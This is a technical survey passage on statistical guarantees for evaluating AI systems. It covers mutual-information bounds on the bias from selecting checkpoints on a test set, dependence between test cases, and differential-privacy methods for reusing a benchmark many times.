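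An evaluator can save more by reducing the variance of each score. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) evaluates agents in games with hidden information, where luck causes much of the variation in payoffs. It corrects each payoff to reduce this variation, stops when a confidence sequence is narrow enough, and reports a 74-fold reduction in cost. Its guarantee assumes that hands are independent and that the agent and its opponents are fixed, so it does not cover an agent that learns between hands.

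*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), which tests whether an update made a model better, worse or neither, cites a limit on how many human labels a language-model judge can save. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its scores with human labels saves at most half the labels that would otherwise be needed. The paper therefore also uses the judge to choose which prompts people should label.

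Combining active selection with a confidence sequence can also increase the number of questions needed. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried several ways of choosing questions from simulated banks of 500. With a betting-based sequence, their most targeted rule needed far more questions than uniform sampling, even when it used the true probability of a correct answer to every question. Each bet has to be small enough that no single result can take the evaluator's money below zero. If some questions have a very low chance of selection, their weights are large, so every bet has to be tiny and the money grows slowly. No selection rule was best in every simulation, but uniform sampling with the betting-based sequence was always competitive.

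## Correcting for selection on the test set with mutual information

When a developer tests 64 checkpoints on the same cases and reports the one with the fewest failures, most of the earlier intervals do not account for the selection bias. Without a fresh test set, the developer can still bound this bias using mutual information, which measures how much the choice of checkpoint reveals about the test data.

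### A bound on the expected bias

Let $S$ be the test data, including every candidate's results, and let $W$ be the candidate that the developer reports. Candidate $w$ has a failure rate $p(w)$ in the target population and an observed rate $\hat p(w)$ on the test. The expected bias is the average of $p(W) - \hat p(W)$ over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of candidate.

The mutual information $I(S;W)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of $S$ and $W$ and the product of their marginal distributions. It is zero if the choice does not depend on the data. If the data determine the choice, the mutual information equals the entropy of $W$, which is at most $\ln M$ for $M$ candidates.

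Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved the basic result. They assume that each candidate's error is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that $E[e^{\lambda(\hat p(w) - p(w))}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. The expected bias is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I(S;W)}$. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 has $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt n)$, so

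$$\big|E[p(W) - \hat p(W)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) develops the same bound for machine learning, where $S$ is the training data and $W$ is the trained model.

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $g$ for which the right-hand side is finite,

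$$E_P[g] \le D(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln E_Q[e^g].$$

Let $P$ be the true joint distribution of $S$ and $W$, and let $Q$ be the version in which they are independent, so that $D(P\,\|\,Q) = I(S;W)$. With $g = \lambda(p(W) - \hat p(W))$ and $\lambda > 0$, the inequality becomes

$$\lambda E[p(W) - \hat p(W)] \le I(S;W) + \ln E_Q\big[e^{\lambda(p(W) - \hat p(W))}\big].$$

Under $Q$ the choice is independent of the data, so we can treat each candidate as if the developer had fixed it in advance. The last expectation is then the one in Hoeffding's proof, which is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$ if the cases are independent. No other step needs independence between cases. Dividing by $\lambda$ leaves $I(S;W)/\lambda + \lambda/(8n)$, which is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\,I(S;W)}$ and gives the bound. Replacing $g$ with $-g$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

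For dependent cases, we can replace $n$ in that step with the number that an earlier exponential bound allows. This is the number of clusters if the clusters are independent, or $n/\chi^*$ for the overlapping groups in Janson's inequality. An effective sample size calculated from the design effect does not guarantee such a bound, because it describes only the variance. But if the observed rates are roughly normal, the clustered standard error can replace $\sigma$.

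### Picking one of 64 checkpoints

Choosing one of 64 checkpoints gives at most $\ln 64 = 4.16$ nats of information about the test set. The expected bias is therefore at most $\sqrt{4.16/2{,}000} = 0.046$ with 1,000 independent cases, or $\sqrt{4.16/200} = 0.144$ if the cases form 100 independent clusters. The table compares these limits, in percentage points, with the actual bias when every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 10% and their errors are unrelated.

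| | 1,000 independent cases | 100 cases, ten copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for any failure rate | 4.6 | 14.4 |
| Estimate from the standard error, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 64}$ | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Actual bias | 2.2 | 6.3 |

Checkpoints from the same training run tend to make the same mistakes, so the real bias is usually smaller than in the last row. The bound does not shrink, because it accounts for the number of candidates but not their shared mistakes.

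We can tighten the bound when failures are rare. If a developer picks the candidate with the lowest observed failure rate, only underestimates matter, and counts of rare events vary less below their mean than Hoeffding's lemma allows. If no candidate fails on more than a fraction $p_{\max}$ of cases, we can replace $\lambda^2/8$ in the proof with $\lambda^2 p_{\max}/2$. The bound becomes $\sqrt{2p_{\max}I(S;W)/n}$, which for 1,000 independent cases and $p_{\max} = 1\%$ is 0.9 percentage points instead of 4.6. This is still large compared with the failure rate, but the actual bias can be large too. If all 64 checkpoints fail on exactly 1% of cases and their errors are unrelated, the winner's observed rate averages about 0.35%.

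### How much a choice reveals

The choice of checkpoint reveals less than $\ln M$ nats about the test set when one checkpoint is the obvious winner. Suppose one checkpoint would win on 90% of test sets, and the other 63 would share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy of the choice is then 0.74 nats, which limits the bias to 1.9 points with 1,000 independent cases. Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 estimates and found that the bias and the entropy both fell as the gap between one estimate and the rest grew. But the entropy depends on how often each checkpoint would win on other test sets, and a developer with only one test set cannot observe this. A guarantee therefore has to use $\ln M$ unless the developer can justify a smaller value.

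Adding randomness to the choice is guaranteed to reduce the mutual information. If the developer picks at random among the eight best of the 64 checkpoints, the mutual information is at most $\ln 64 - \ln 8 = 2.08$ nats, which lowers the limit to 3.2 points. However, the developer will often deploy a slightly worse checkpoint. Russo and Zou also tried a smoother rule, common in differential privacy, that favours better scores without always taking the best. It reduced the bias, but it also picked fewer of the truly better candidates when the real differences were moderate.

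Selection on the test set biases the reported scores only as far as the choice carries information about those scores. For example, a developer could choose a checkpoint by its average answer length on the test prompts and then report its failure rate. The choice depends entirely on the test data, but it biases the failure rate only as far as answer lengths carry information about failures. This fits the small gap that Chang and colleagues found when they picked checkpoints without using the correct answers.

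Counting candidates is harder when the developer improves a system step by step. Russo and Zou count every analysis the analyst could have reported, including those the analyst never ran. Suppose a developer edits a prompt in ten rounds, each time testing four variants from a fixed list and keeping the best. The developer tests only 40 variants, but the process could have ended in $4^{10}$ different prompts. The logarithm of that number is 13.9 nats, which gives a limit of 8.3 points for 1,000 independent cases.

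A developer who reads the failed cases and writes a new prompt in response can't make this calculation, because there is no list of possible prompts. The number of possible texts of a given length gives a crude limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), a prompt of 100 tokens can carry up to 1,151 nats, which gives a bias limit of 76 points. The actual bias may be small, but a guarantee would need a fresh test set.

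### Expected bias and random error

If the developer chose one model before the test, the mutual information is zero, and so is the bound on the bias, even if all 1,000 cases are copies of a single case. The bound is correct because the observed rate is unbiased. But if the model answers every copy in the same way, the observed rate will be either 0% or 100%. A complete guarantee has to cover this random error as well as the bias.

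Russo and Zou bound the average squared error by $1.25\sigma^2 + 10\sigma^2 I(S;W)$. If the model is fixed in advance, $I(S;W)$ is zero, and taking the square root gives a typical error of at most 1.8 points with 1,000 independent cases and 5.6 points with 100 clusters. For the best of 64 checkpoints, the limits are 10 and 33 points, mainly because the constant 10 is loose.

For a finite list of candidates, the developer can get a tighter and more useful statement by dividing the permitted error among them, as in the correction for C3LLM's many intervals. Whichever candidate the developer picks, its interval is valid, with a half-width of

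$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the error bound for 64 checkpoints is 0.063 with 1,000 independent cases and 0.198 with 100 clusters. For a single model chosen in advance, the corresponding bounds are 0.043 and 0.136.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, distinguish guarantees in expectation from guarantees that hold with high probability, known in this field as PAC-Bayesian. PAC-Bayesian bounds often replace mutual information with the relative entropy between the distribution of the chosen model and a reference distribution that the developer fixes before seeing the data. If the reference gives 64 checkpoints equal weight and the developer picks one of them, the relative entropy is exactly $\ln 64$, so the number of candidates again enters the bound through its logarithm.

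The formula also shows when it is better to split the test set. If a developer uses half the cases to choose a candidate and the other half to report its rate, the reported rate has no selection bias but is based on only $n/2$ cases. At 95% confidence, the correction and the split give the same half-width for 40 candidates, and the split gives a narrower interval for more than 40. The developer has to split by whole clusters, since otherwise cases from one template would appear in both halves. Choosing on half the data also makes it less likely that the best candidate is chosen.

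### Information about one case at a time

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, measure how much the choice reveals about each case separately. Let $Z_i$ be the results of all candidates on case $i$, and let $X_i(w)$ be candidate $w$'s score on it. The expected bias is an average over cases:

$$E[p(W) - \hat p(W)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(E[p(W)] - E[X_i(W)]\Big).$$

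Each term is the bias on a test set of size 1, so the basic bound with $n = 1$ applies to it:

$$\big|E[p(W) - \hat p(W)]\big| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{I(Z_i;W)}{2}}.$$

This argument involves only one case at a time, so the cases may depend on one another in any way, as long as each has the same distribution as the target population.

If the test cases are independent, the values of $I(Z_i;W)$ add up to at most $I(S;W)$. For a given sum, the average of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, so the new bound is never worse than $\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2n)}$. If all $n$ cases are copies of one case, each $Z_i$ contains everything in $S$, so every term in the average equals $\sqrt{I(S;W)/2}$ and adding more copies does not reduce the bound.

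With 100 independent clusters of copies, the information that the choice of checkpoint gives about each cluster sums to at most $I(S;W)$ across clusters. The bound is therefore at most $\sqrt{I(S;W)/200}$, or 0.144 for 64 checkpoints, whether each cluster has ten copies or 1,000. If the cases in a cluster are related but not identical, the choice may give less information about one case than about the whole cluster, which would make the bound smaller.

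Bu and colleagues wanted a bound for procedures whose output can take infinitely many values. For example, the average of 1,000 independent normal measurements has infinite mutual information with the full dataset, because the data determine it exactly. But it gives only about 0.0005 nats of information about any single measurement, so each term in their bound is small. They also say their bound is easier to estimate from samples than earlier ones. In an evaluation, though, estimating $I(Z_i;W)$ would mean repeating the selection on many fresh test sets, and a developer who had those could measure the bias directly.

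### The conditional version

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid infinite values in another way. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, describe the construction. Imagine $n$ pairs of independent cases, which together form a "supersample" $\tilde Z$. A fair coin decides which case from each pair enters the test set. Let $U$ be the list of coin flips. The conditional mutual information $I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)$ measures how well someone who knows all $2n$ cases, and sees which candidate won, could tell which cases the developer used. It is at most $n\ln 2$, and the bound is

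$$E[p(W) - \hat p(W)] \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)}{n}}.$$

Once the supersample is fixed, the only randomness in the comparison between used and unused cases comes from the coins. Each flip swaps the two cases in one pair, and the flips are independent by construction, so the product step in the proof works even if the pairs are related. However, the result only bounds the difference between the used and unused halves. Extending it to the failure rate in the target population also requires the unused half to be independent of the test set. If both halves share templates, the unused half will reflect the same lucky or unlucky draw of templates, and the bound does not cover new ones.

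The solution is to pair whole clusters. Each pair contains two independent clusters of the same design, such as two templates with ten prompts each, and one coin flip decides which cluster enters the test set. The $n$ in the bound is then the number of pairs. The developer does not have to collect the unused clusters, because the supersample is used only in the proof. A developer who had those clusters could test the winner on them instead.

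For a short list of candidates, this version is worse than the basic one. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the conditional information never exceeds $I(S;W)$, but the bound multiplies it by a constant four times as large. If we know only that the information is at most $\ln 64$, the limit for 100 clusters rises from 0.144 to 0.288.

The conditional version is more useful for a continuous choice, such as the alarm threshold of a safety monitor. If the developer always sets the threshold equal to one of the monitor's observed scores, and scores can take any real value, $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Given the supersample, though, a threshold chosen this way from 1,000 independent cases can take at most 2,000 values, so the conditional mutual information is at most $\ln 2{,}000 = 7.6$ nats. The expected bias of the monitor's measured error rate is then at most 12.3 percentage points. The developer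 can get a tighter bound by choosing from 100 thresholds fixed in advance. The mutual information is then at most $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, and the basic bound limits the expected bias to 4.8 points.

### Adding dependence in time

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) combines mutual information with mixing. The model $W$ is trained to predict the next token in a text. Its training data $S$ consist of $N$ independent trajectories of $T$ tokens each, and each token's distribution depends on a limited number of earlier tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln(\text{probability the model gave to the actual next token})$.

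Let $d$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $L$ the number of earlier tokens that the model uses, and $B$ a limit on the size of the model's raw output scores. The expected gap between the loss on new text and the loss on the training data is at most

$$\big(2B(1+2L) + \ln d\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}\,I(S;W)}{2NT}}.$$

The proof again starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Since the trajectories are independent, the exponential splits into one factor per trajectory. Within a trajectory, the proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one for Markov chains, which requires a bound on how much the total loss can change when one token changes. The loss on that token can change by up to $2B + \ln d$, and the loss on each of the next $L$ tokens by up to $4B$. Together these give the constant in front.

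The two kinds of dependence appear as separate factors in the bound. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much the model depends on its data, and $\tau_{\min}$, a quantity based on the mixing time, measures how much the tokens depend on one another. If the model is independent of the data, the bound is zero however slowly the text mixes.

To calculate $\tau_{\min}$, let $\tau(\delta)$ be the number of steps after which any two starting states lead to distributions within $\delta$ of each other, and minimise $\tau(\delta)\big[(2-\delta)/(1-\delta)\big]^2$ over $\delta$. The result is at least 4, even for independent tokens. For the two-state chain with second eigenvalue 0.9, it is 59, while the Markov inequality of Fan and colleagues has a factor of only 19. If a developer picks the best of 64 monitors on a 10,000-step log of this chain, the upper bound on the bias is 11.1 points with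 the factor of 59 and 6.3 points with the factor of 19.

The proof treats the tokens as a Markov chain, so it has a gap when a token depends on more than the one before it. Suppose the first two tokens are independent coin flips, and every later token copies the one two places earlier. Neighbouring tokens are independent, so $\tau(0) = 1$ and $\tau_{\min} = 4$. The bound therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, although each trajectory contains only two independent coin flips.

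A refinement in the same paper avoids this problem by using the last $L$ tokens as the state. These histories form a Markov chain if the text's own memory is no longer than $L$ tokens. The constant falls to $2B + \ln d$, and $\tilde\tau_{\min}$, calculated for the histories, replaces $\tau_{\min}$. In the example with copied tokens, different histories never merge, so the refined bound correctly gives no guarantee. The bound still depends on the context length, because two histories that end in different tokens can't become identical until those tokens have dropped out, which takes $L$ steps. Hence $\tilde\tau_{\min}$ is at least $4L$.

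### Is the bound informative for a large language model?

An example model has 10 billion 16-bit parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, its context length is 8,192 and $B$ is 20. The mutual information cannot exceed the storage capacity of the parameters, which is about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ nats. The table assumes fully independent tokens, which is the most favourable mixing possible.

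| | Original bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in front | 655,000 | 51.5 |
| Mixing factor | 4 | 32,768 |
| Limit on the gap, in nats per token | 98,000 | 690 |
| Information allowed for a gap of at most 0.1 nats | 0.12 nats | 2,300 nats |

Neither limit is informative, because the loss cannot exceed 51.5 nats under these assumptions. For the refined bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the model could retain only 2,300 nats, or about 415 bytes, of information about its training data. The original bound would allow less than one bit. Real text is also far from independent, which makes both limits worse.

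Kavian and colleagues designed this bound for training. A small gap would mean that the training loss predicts the loss on new text from the same source, but we could infer little from that about safety tests. To use the argument for evaluation, we have to let $S$ be the test data and $W$ the system that the developer picked. Kavian and colleagues also give a version for 0/1 losses, where the refined bound is $\sqrt{\tilde\tau_{\min}I(S;W)/(2NT)}$.

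For multi-turn sessions, even the refined bound rarely improves the guarantee. Scoring each session by its fraction of failures gives the bound $\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2N)}$ without any mixing assumption. The refined bound is smaller only if $\tilde\tau_{\min} < T$, which requires sessions more than four times as long as the context. A chatbot that keeps the whole conversation in its context never meets this condition. With 64 checkpoints and 1,000 sessions, its session-level bound is 0.046 and its refined bound is at least 0.091.

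### The rate–distortion version

Training usually produces continuous parameters, so $I(S;W)$ can be infinite, like the information in the continuous threshold. Kavian and colleagues deal with this by replacing the model with a coarser copy $\hat W$. The copy may change the expected gap by at most $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. Let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest possible value of $I(S;\hat W)$ for such a copy. The gap is then at most

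$$\big(2B(1+2L) + \ln d\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}R(\varepsilon)}{2NT}} + \varepsilon.$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ allows a cruder copy, which carries less information but directly adds more to the bound. The copy is used only in the proof, so the developer can still deploy the original model.

The paper constructs such copies for a linear predictor and for a model with a single attention layer. It drops small groups of weights, projects the rest at random into fewer dimensions, and adds noise. For the attention model, the refined limit grows in proportion to

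$$\frac{C^4 L}{\theta^2}\sqrt{\frac{\tilde\tau_{\min}\ln(LdNT)}{NT}},$$

where $C$ limits the size of the weight matrices and $\theta$ is the margin by which the correct token must beat the others. With $C = 10$, $\theta = 1$ and the other values as before, this is about 33,000, even without the hidden constant. The loss in this case is an error rate, which can't exceed 1.

### Experiments on context length

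Kavian and colleagues also tested whether longer contexts widen the gap in practice. They trained a transformer with about 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with contexts from 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts lowered both the training loss and the test loss over most of the range, but the training loss fell further, so the gap grew.

They then trained a smaller model on ETTh2, hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. The test loss fell from about 0.82 with 2 hours of context to 0.73 with 32 hours, and then stopped improving. The gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17. In a separate analysis, they found no statistically supported benefit from more than 24 hours of history.

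These results agree with the direction of the bound but do not test its size, and the paper does not present them as a test of it. In the TinyStories runs, a simpler possible explanation is that more training on the same stories widened the gap by itself. Every model trained for the same number of steps, with 64 text windows per step, so the model with the longest context made 64 times as many training predictions as the one with the shortest.

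A follow-up, *On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data* (Kavian, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to several devices that train a shared model on their own data streams. The limit again grows with the square root of the mixing time. It also grows when the devices combine their models more often, although frequent combination may help training.

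## Reusing a correlated test set many times

The keeper of a private benchmark cannot list in advance every system that developers might submit. Developers submit a system, see its score, and use that score to design the next one, sometimes for years. The keeper wants every score to be close to the system's true rate, even when developers used earlier scores to build the system.

### The game between analyst and mechanism

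Adaptive data analysis, the field that studies this problem, treats it as a game between an analyst (the developers) and a mechanism (the keeper's rule for answering). Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, set it out as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a distribution over whole test sets, and the mechanism receives one test set of $n$ cases from it.
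2. In each of $k$ rounds, the analyst submits a query, which gives every possible case a score between 0 and 1. For example, a query can record whether a particular system fails on the case.
3. The mechanism returns a number, and the analyst can use it to choose the next query.

The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, all $k$ answers are within $\alpha$ of the true means. The analyst in this game tries to make the mechanism fail, so a guarantee against this analyst also covers developers who are not trying to do so.

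The simplest mechanism returns the exact test score. If the analyst fixes 1,000 queries in advance and the test set has 1,000 independent cases, then with 95% confidence all the scores are within 7.3 percentage points of their true means. The errors can be much larger if the queries are adaptive, meaning that the analyst chooses them after seeing earlier scores. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions and the analyst submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. The analyst reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. The vote is right on about 79% of the test questions but only half of new ones.

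Correlation makes this attack more effective. With 1,000 independent questions, 100 random classifiers raise the vote's test score to about 60%. If the 1,000 questions are instead 100 distinct questions repeated ten times each, the same 100 classifiers raise it to 79%.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) reports that exact answers need a sample size $n$ of order $\ln(k)/\alpha^2$ when the queries are fixed in advance and $k/\alpha^2$ when they are adaptive.

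### Why noisy answers protect a test set

The standard defence is differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. In this section, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are its two parameters. A randomised mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any test sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one case and any set $E$ of possible outputs,

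$$P(M(S) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(S') \in E) + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the answers reveal little about any single case. Replacing one case changes a test score by at most $1/n$, so the mechanism can hide the change by adding random noise. Laplace noise with scale $b = 1/(n\varepsilon)$, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$, gives $\delta = 0$.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes two properties that extend this protection to the analyst's whole series of queries. Anything the analyst computes from differentially private answers is equally private, and a series of private answers is still private, but with weaker parameters. For $k$ answers, $\varepsilon$ grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt k$.

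To see why privacy prevents overfitting, let $h_S$ be a query that the analyst designs after seeing private answers about $S$. Draw a fresh case $z$, and let $S'$ be the test set with $z$ in place of case $x_i$. Then

$$E[h_S(x_i)] \le e^{\varepsilon} E[h_{S'}(x_i)] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon} E[h_S(z)] + \delta.$$

The inequality follows from the definition of privacy. The equality holds because $x_i$ and $z$ are interchangeable when the cases are independent. In $h_{S'}(x_i)$, the mechanism did not use $x_i$. The expected test score therefore exceeds the expected score on new cases by at most $e^\varepsilon - 1 + \delta$.

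*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) first proved that private answers generalise in this way. Bassily and colleagues improved the result, showing that $n$ of order $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed accuracy, the mechanism can answer on the order of $n^2$ adaptive queries, compared with $n$ for exact answers. No computationally efficient mechanism can do better against every analyst. Slower mechanisms can answer nearly exponentially many queries, but their running time grows with the number of possible cases, which is enormous for text.

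### A single query that no mechanism can answer

All of this assumes independent cases. Rapoport and colleagues use a toy example to show what can go wrong without that assumption. The analyst secretly picks one of two distributions. Under both, every case in the test set has the value 1/2 with 50% probability. Otherwise, every case is 0 under the first distribution and 1 under the second. The query is the average value, and its true mean is 1/4 under the first distribution and 3/4 under the second.

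If every value in the test set is 1/2, either distribution could have produced it, so any answer the mechanism gives is off by at least 1/4 from one of the two means. Neither a larger test set nor added noise helps. This failure takes only one query, so the analyst does not need to adapt. To make the problem solvable, we have to restrict either the dependence between cases or the queries.

### Limiting the dependence

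Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, limit how much the rest of the test set reveals about one case. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the whole test set, $\mu_i$ the distribution of case $i$ on its own, and $\mu_i(\cdot \mid x^{-i})$ its distribution given all the other cases. The Gibbs dependence is

$$\psi = \sup_x \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\mu_i - \mu_i(\cdot \mid x^{-i})\big\|_{TV}.$$

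The total variation distance, written $\|\cdot\|_{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. So $\psi$ is 0 for independent cases and never exceeds 1.

Their Theorem 1.4 concerns an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private mechanism whose answers are all within $\alpha$ of the exact test scores, except with probability $\beta$. If $n \ge \ln(2k\varepsilon/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, all $k$ answers are within

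$$\alpha + 10\varepsilon + 2\psi$$

of the true means, except with probability $\beta + \delta/\varepsilon$. The proof uses the same replacement step as before. With dependent cases, $z$ has to come from the distribution of case $i$ given the others, so that the test set keeps its original distribution. The score on $z$ then differs from the score on a truly new case by at most $\psi$, on average over $i$. If $\psi$ is no larger than the error the keeper can accept, the mechanism can still answer on the order of $n^2$ queries.

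Kontorovich and colleagues also show that the $\psi$ term cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. In their example, each test set has a secret number, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each case in the set equals that number with probability $\psi$, and is otherwise a new random number. A private algorithm can find the secret number in a large enough test set, because the number appears many times and the algorithm does not rely on any single copy. The query "is this case the secret number?" then has a test score of about $\psi$, but its true mean is zero, because another test set would have a different secret number.

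The bound is useless if every prompt in a benchmark has a near-copy elsewhere in it and the prompts are too varied to guess without seeing the copy. Given the rest of the test set, each prompt must be close to its copy, in a region that would otherwise have almost no probability. The total variation distance and therefore $\psi$ are then close to 1, and the bound allows an error of about 2 on a score between 0 and 1. Even if only 50 of 1,000 prompts have near-copies, $\psi$ is about 0.05 and the bound adds ten percentage points to the allowed error.

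The keeper should therefore apply the theorem to whole clusters. If 1,000 prompts come from 100 independently drawn templates, each template's ten prompts become one data point, scored by their average. Then $\psi = 0$ and $n = 100$. Replacing one template can change the overall score by 1/100, so the noise has to be ten times as large as for 1,000 independent prompts. The number of allowed queries grows with $n^2$, so it falls by a factor of about 100. If the clusters differ in size and the keeper reports the average over prompts, the noise has to be large enough to mask the effect of replacing the largest cluster.

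Kontorovich and colleagues suggest keeping only one step in every $t$ of a time-ordered log. For the earlier two-state system with second eigenvalue 0.9, keeping every 44th step reduces $\psi$ to about 0.01 but leaves only 227 of 10,000 steps. They also state that this method reduces $\psi$ to at most $\psi^t$. This is false for this system, where $\psi$ is 0.497 for the full log and 0.489 for every second step, above $0.497^2 = 0.247$. Their usable corollary relies on a weaker quantity and would require keeping only every 832nd step to reach the same $\psi$ of 0.01.

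### Limiting the queries

*Typical Stability* (Bassily and Freund, 2016) allows any dependence between cases but restricts the analyst to concentrated queries. If such a query is fixed before the test set is drawn, its score is within some width $w$ of its true mean, except with a small probability $\gamma$. This excludes the query in the toy example, whose score always differs from its true mean by 1/4.

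They replace differential privacy with typical stability. A mechanism is typically stable if its answers have almost the same distribution for nearly all test sets that the data distribution could produce. The answers can then reveal what typical test sets have in common, but not which one the keeper holds. To achieve this, the keeper adds noise to each answer in proportion to the width of the query's confidence interval.

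Typical stability requires much more noise than differential privacy, because the noise has to hide the replacement of the entire test set rather than of one case. Replacing one case changes a score by up to $1/n$, while replacing the entire test set changes it by about $1/\sqrt n$ even if the cases are independent. With either method, the noise needed for $k$ queries grows in proportion to $\sqrt k$, so it reaches a given size after about $n^2$ queries under differential privacy but after only about $n$ under typical stability.

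Rapoport and colleagues prove the positive result more simply, by comparing three mechanisms:

- The real mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale $b$ to the test score.
- An imaginary oracle adds the same kind of noise to the true mean.
- An imaginary hybrid copies the real mechanism, but switches permanently to the oracle if a test score ever misses its true mean by more than $w$.

The hybrid's and the oracle's answers are centred at most $w$ apart, so the probabilities of any single answer differ by a factor of at most $e^{w/b}$. Over $k$ answers the differences partly cancel, and the combined factor is typically around $e^{w\sqrt k/b}$. If $b$ is much larger than $w\sqrt k$, the analyst can hardly tell the two apart. The oracle does not use the test set, so its answers cannot help the analyst overfit, and all $k$ test scores are accurate except with probability $k\gamma$. With the hybrid,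 the scores must be accurate with nearly the same probability. As long as they are accurate, the hybrid never switches, so it behaves exactly like the real mechanism.

They also prove that adding noise cannot do much better. In their hard case, the test set consists of $1/w$ different items, each repeated $wn$ times, and one hidden number determines all of them. The attacker's queries give random scores of 0 or 1 to the candidates for the first item, and 0 to everything else. The test score of such a query is always between 0 and $w$, so it is allowed. Each noisy answer is slightly correlated with the score the query gave to the true first item, and the attacker keeps a running tally for every candidate. After on the order of $1/w^2$ queries, up to a logarithmic factor, the true item has the highest tally, and the attacker can work out the whole test set from it. A final query that scores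 1 on exactly those items has a test score of 1, but a true mean close to zero.

If the queries are as concentrated as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for independent cases, no mechanism that adds independent noise from a fixed distribution can answer more than on the order of $n$ of them. The theorem leaves open whether other mechanisms could answer more. Its hard case is extreme, because a single hidden number determines the whole test set. With independent clusters, differential privacy still allows the number of queries to grow with the square of the number of clusters.

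### Counting the possible feedback

The keeper can also restrict what developers see, without adding noise. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that feedback that can take only $N$ forms can lead developers to at most $N$ different systems. The keeper can then divide the permitted error probability by $N$, as for a fixed list of $N$ candidates.

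This argument assumes nothing about the distribution of the test data. It requires only an interval that would be valid for each system if the developer had fixed that system in advance, so the keeper can use the earlier bounds for clusters, overlapping groups or Markov chains. The intervals must be valid at very high confidence, which rules out intervals based on a normal approximation and the earlier β-mixing bound, whose confidence cannot exceed 99.87%.

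Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a version that returns one bit per query, indicating whether the new system beats the best so far. With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, counting the first system as one, the seventh improvement can occur after any of $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, sequences of bits. With 5,000 independent cases, the score of the system that makes the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of the truth, and the first system's score is within 2.4. If the cases form 500 independent clusters, these limits are 14.9 and 7.5 points.

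For a safety test, the exact binomial limit is more useful. If the seventh improvement has no failures in 2,000 independent sessions, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.1%, compared with 0.15% for a system fixed in advance.

The table compares the number of independent cases or clusters needed for 1,000 queries, with errors of at most ten percentage points and 95% confidence. The figures for the private mechanism use the constants in Theorem 1.4 with $\psi = 0$, and the last row uses the constants in the three-mechanism proof.

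| Method | Scores it covers | Independent units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers to queries fixed in advance | All 1,000 | 530 |
| One bit per query, at most seven improvements | Only the improvements | 2,000 |
| New cases for every query | All 1,000 | 530,000 |
| Differentially private Laplace noise | All 1,000 | 5.7 million |
| Laplace noise for concentrated queries | All 1,000 | About 740 billion |

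With these constants, private noise needs less data than new cases only when there are more than about 115,000 queries. Sharper proofs would lower the last two numbers, but most safety benchmarks have at most a few thousand cases.

### Overfitting on real leaderboards

Real developers do much less damage than the theoretical attacker. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reviews earlier studies of ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. In both cases, models ranked in a similar order on fresh data and on the heavily reused data.

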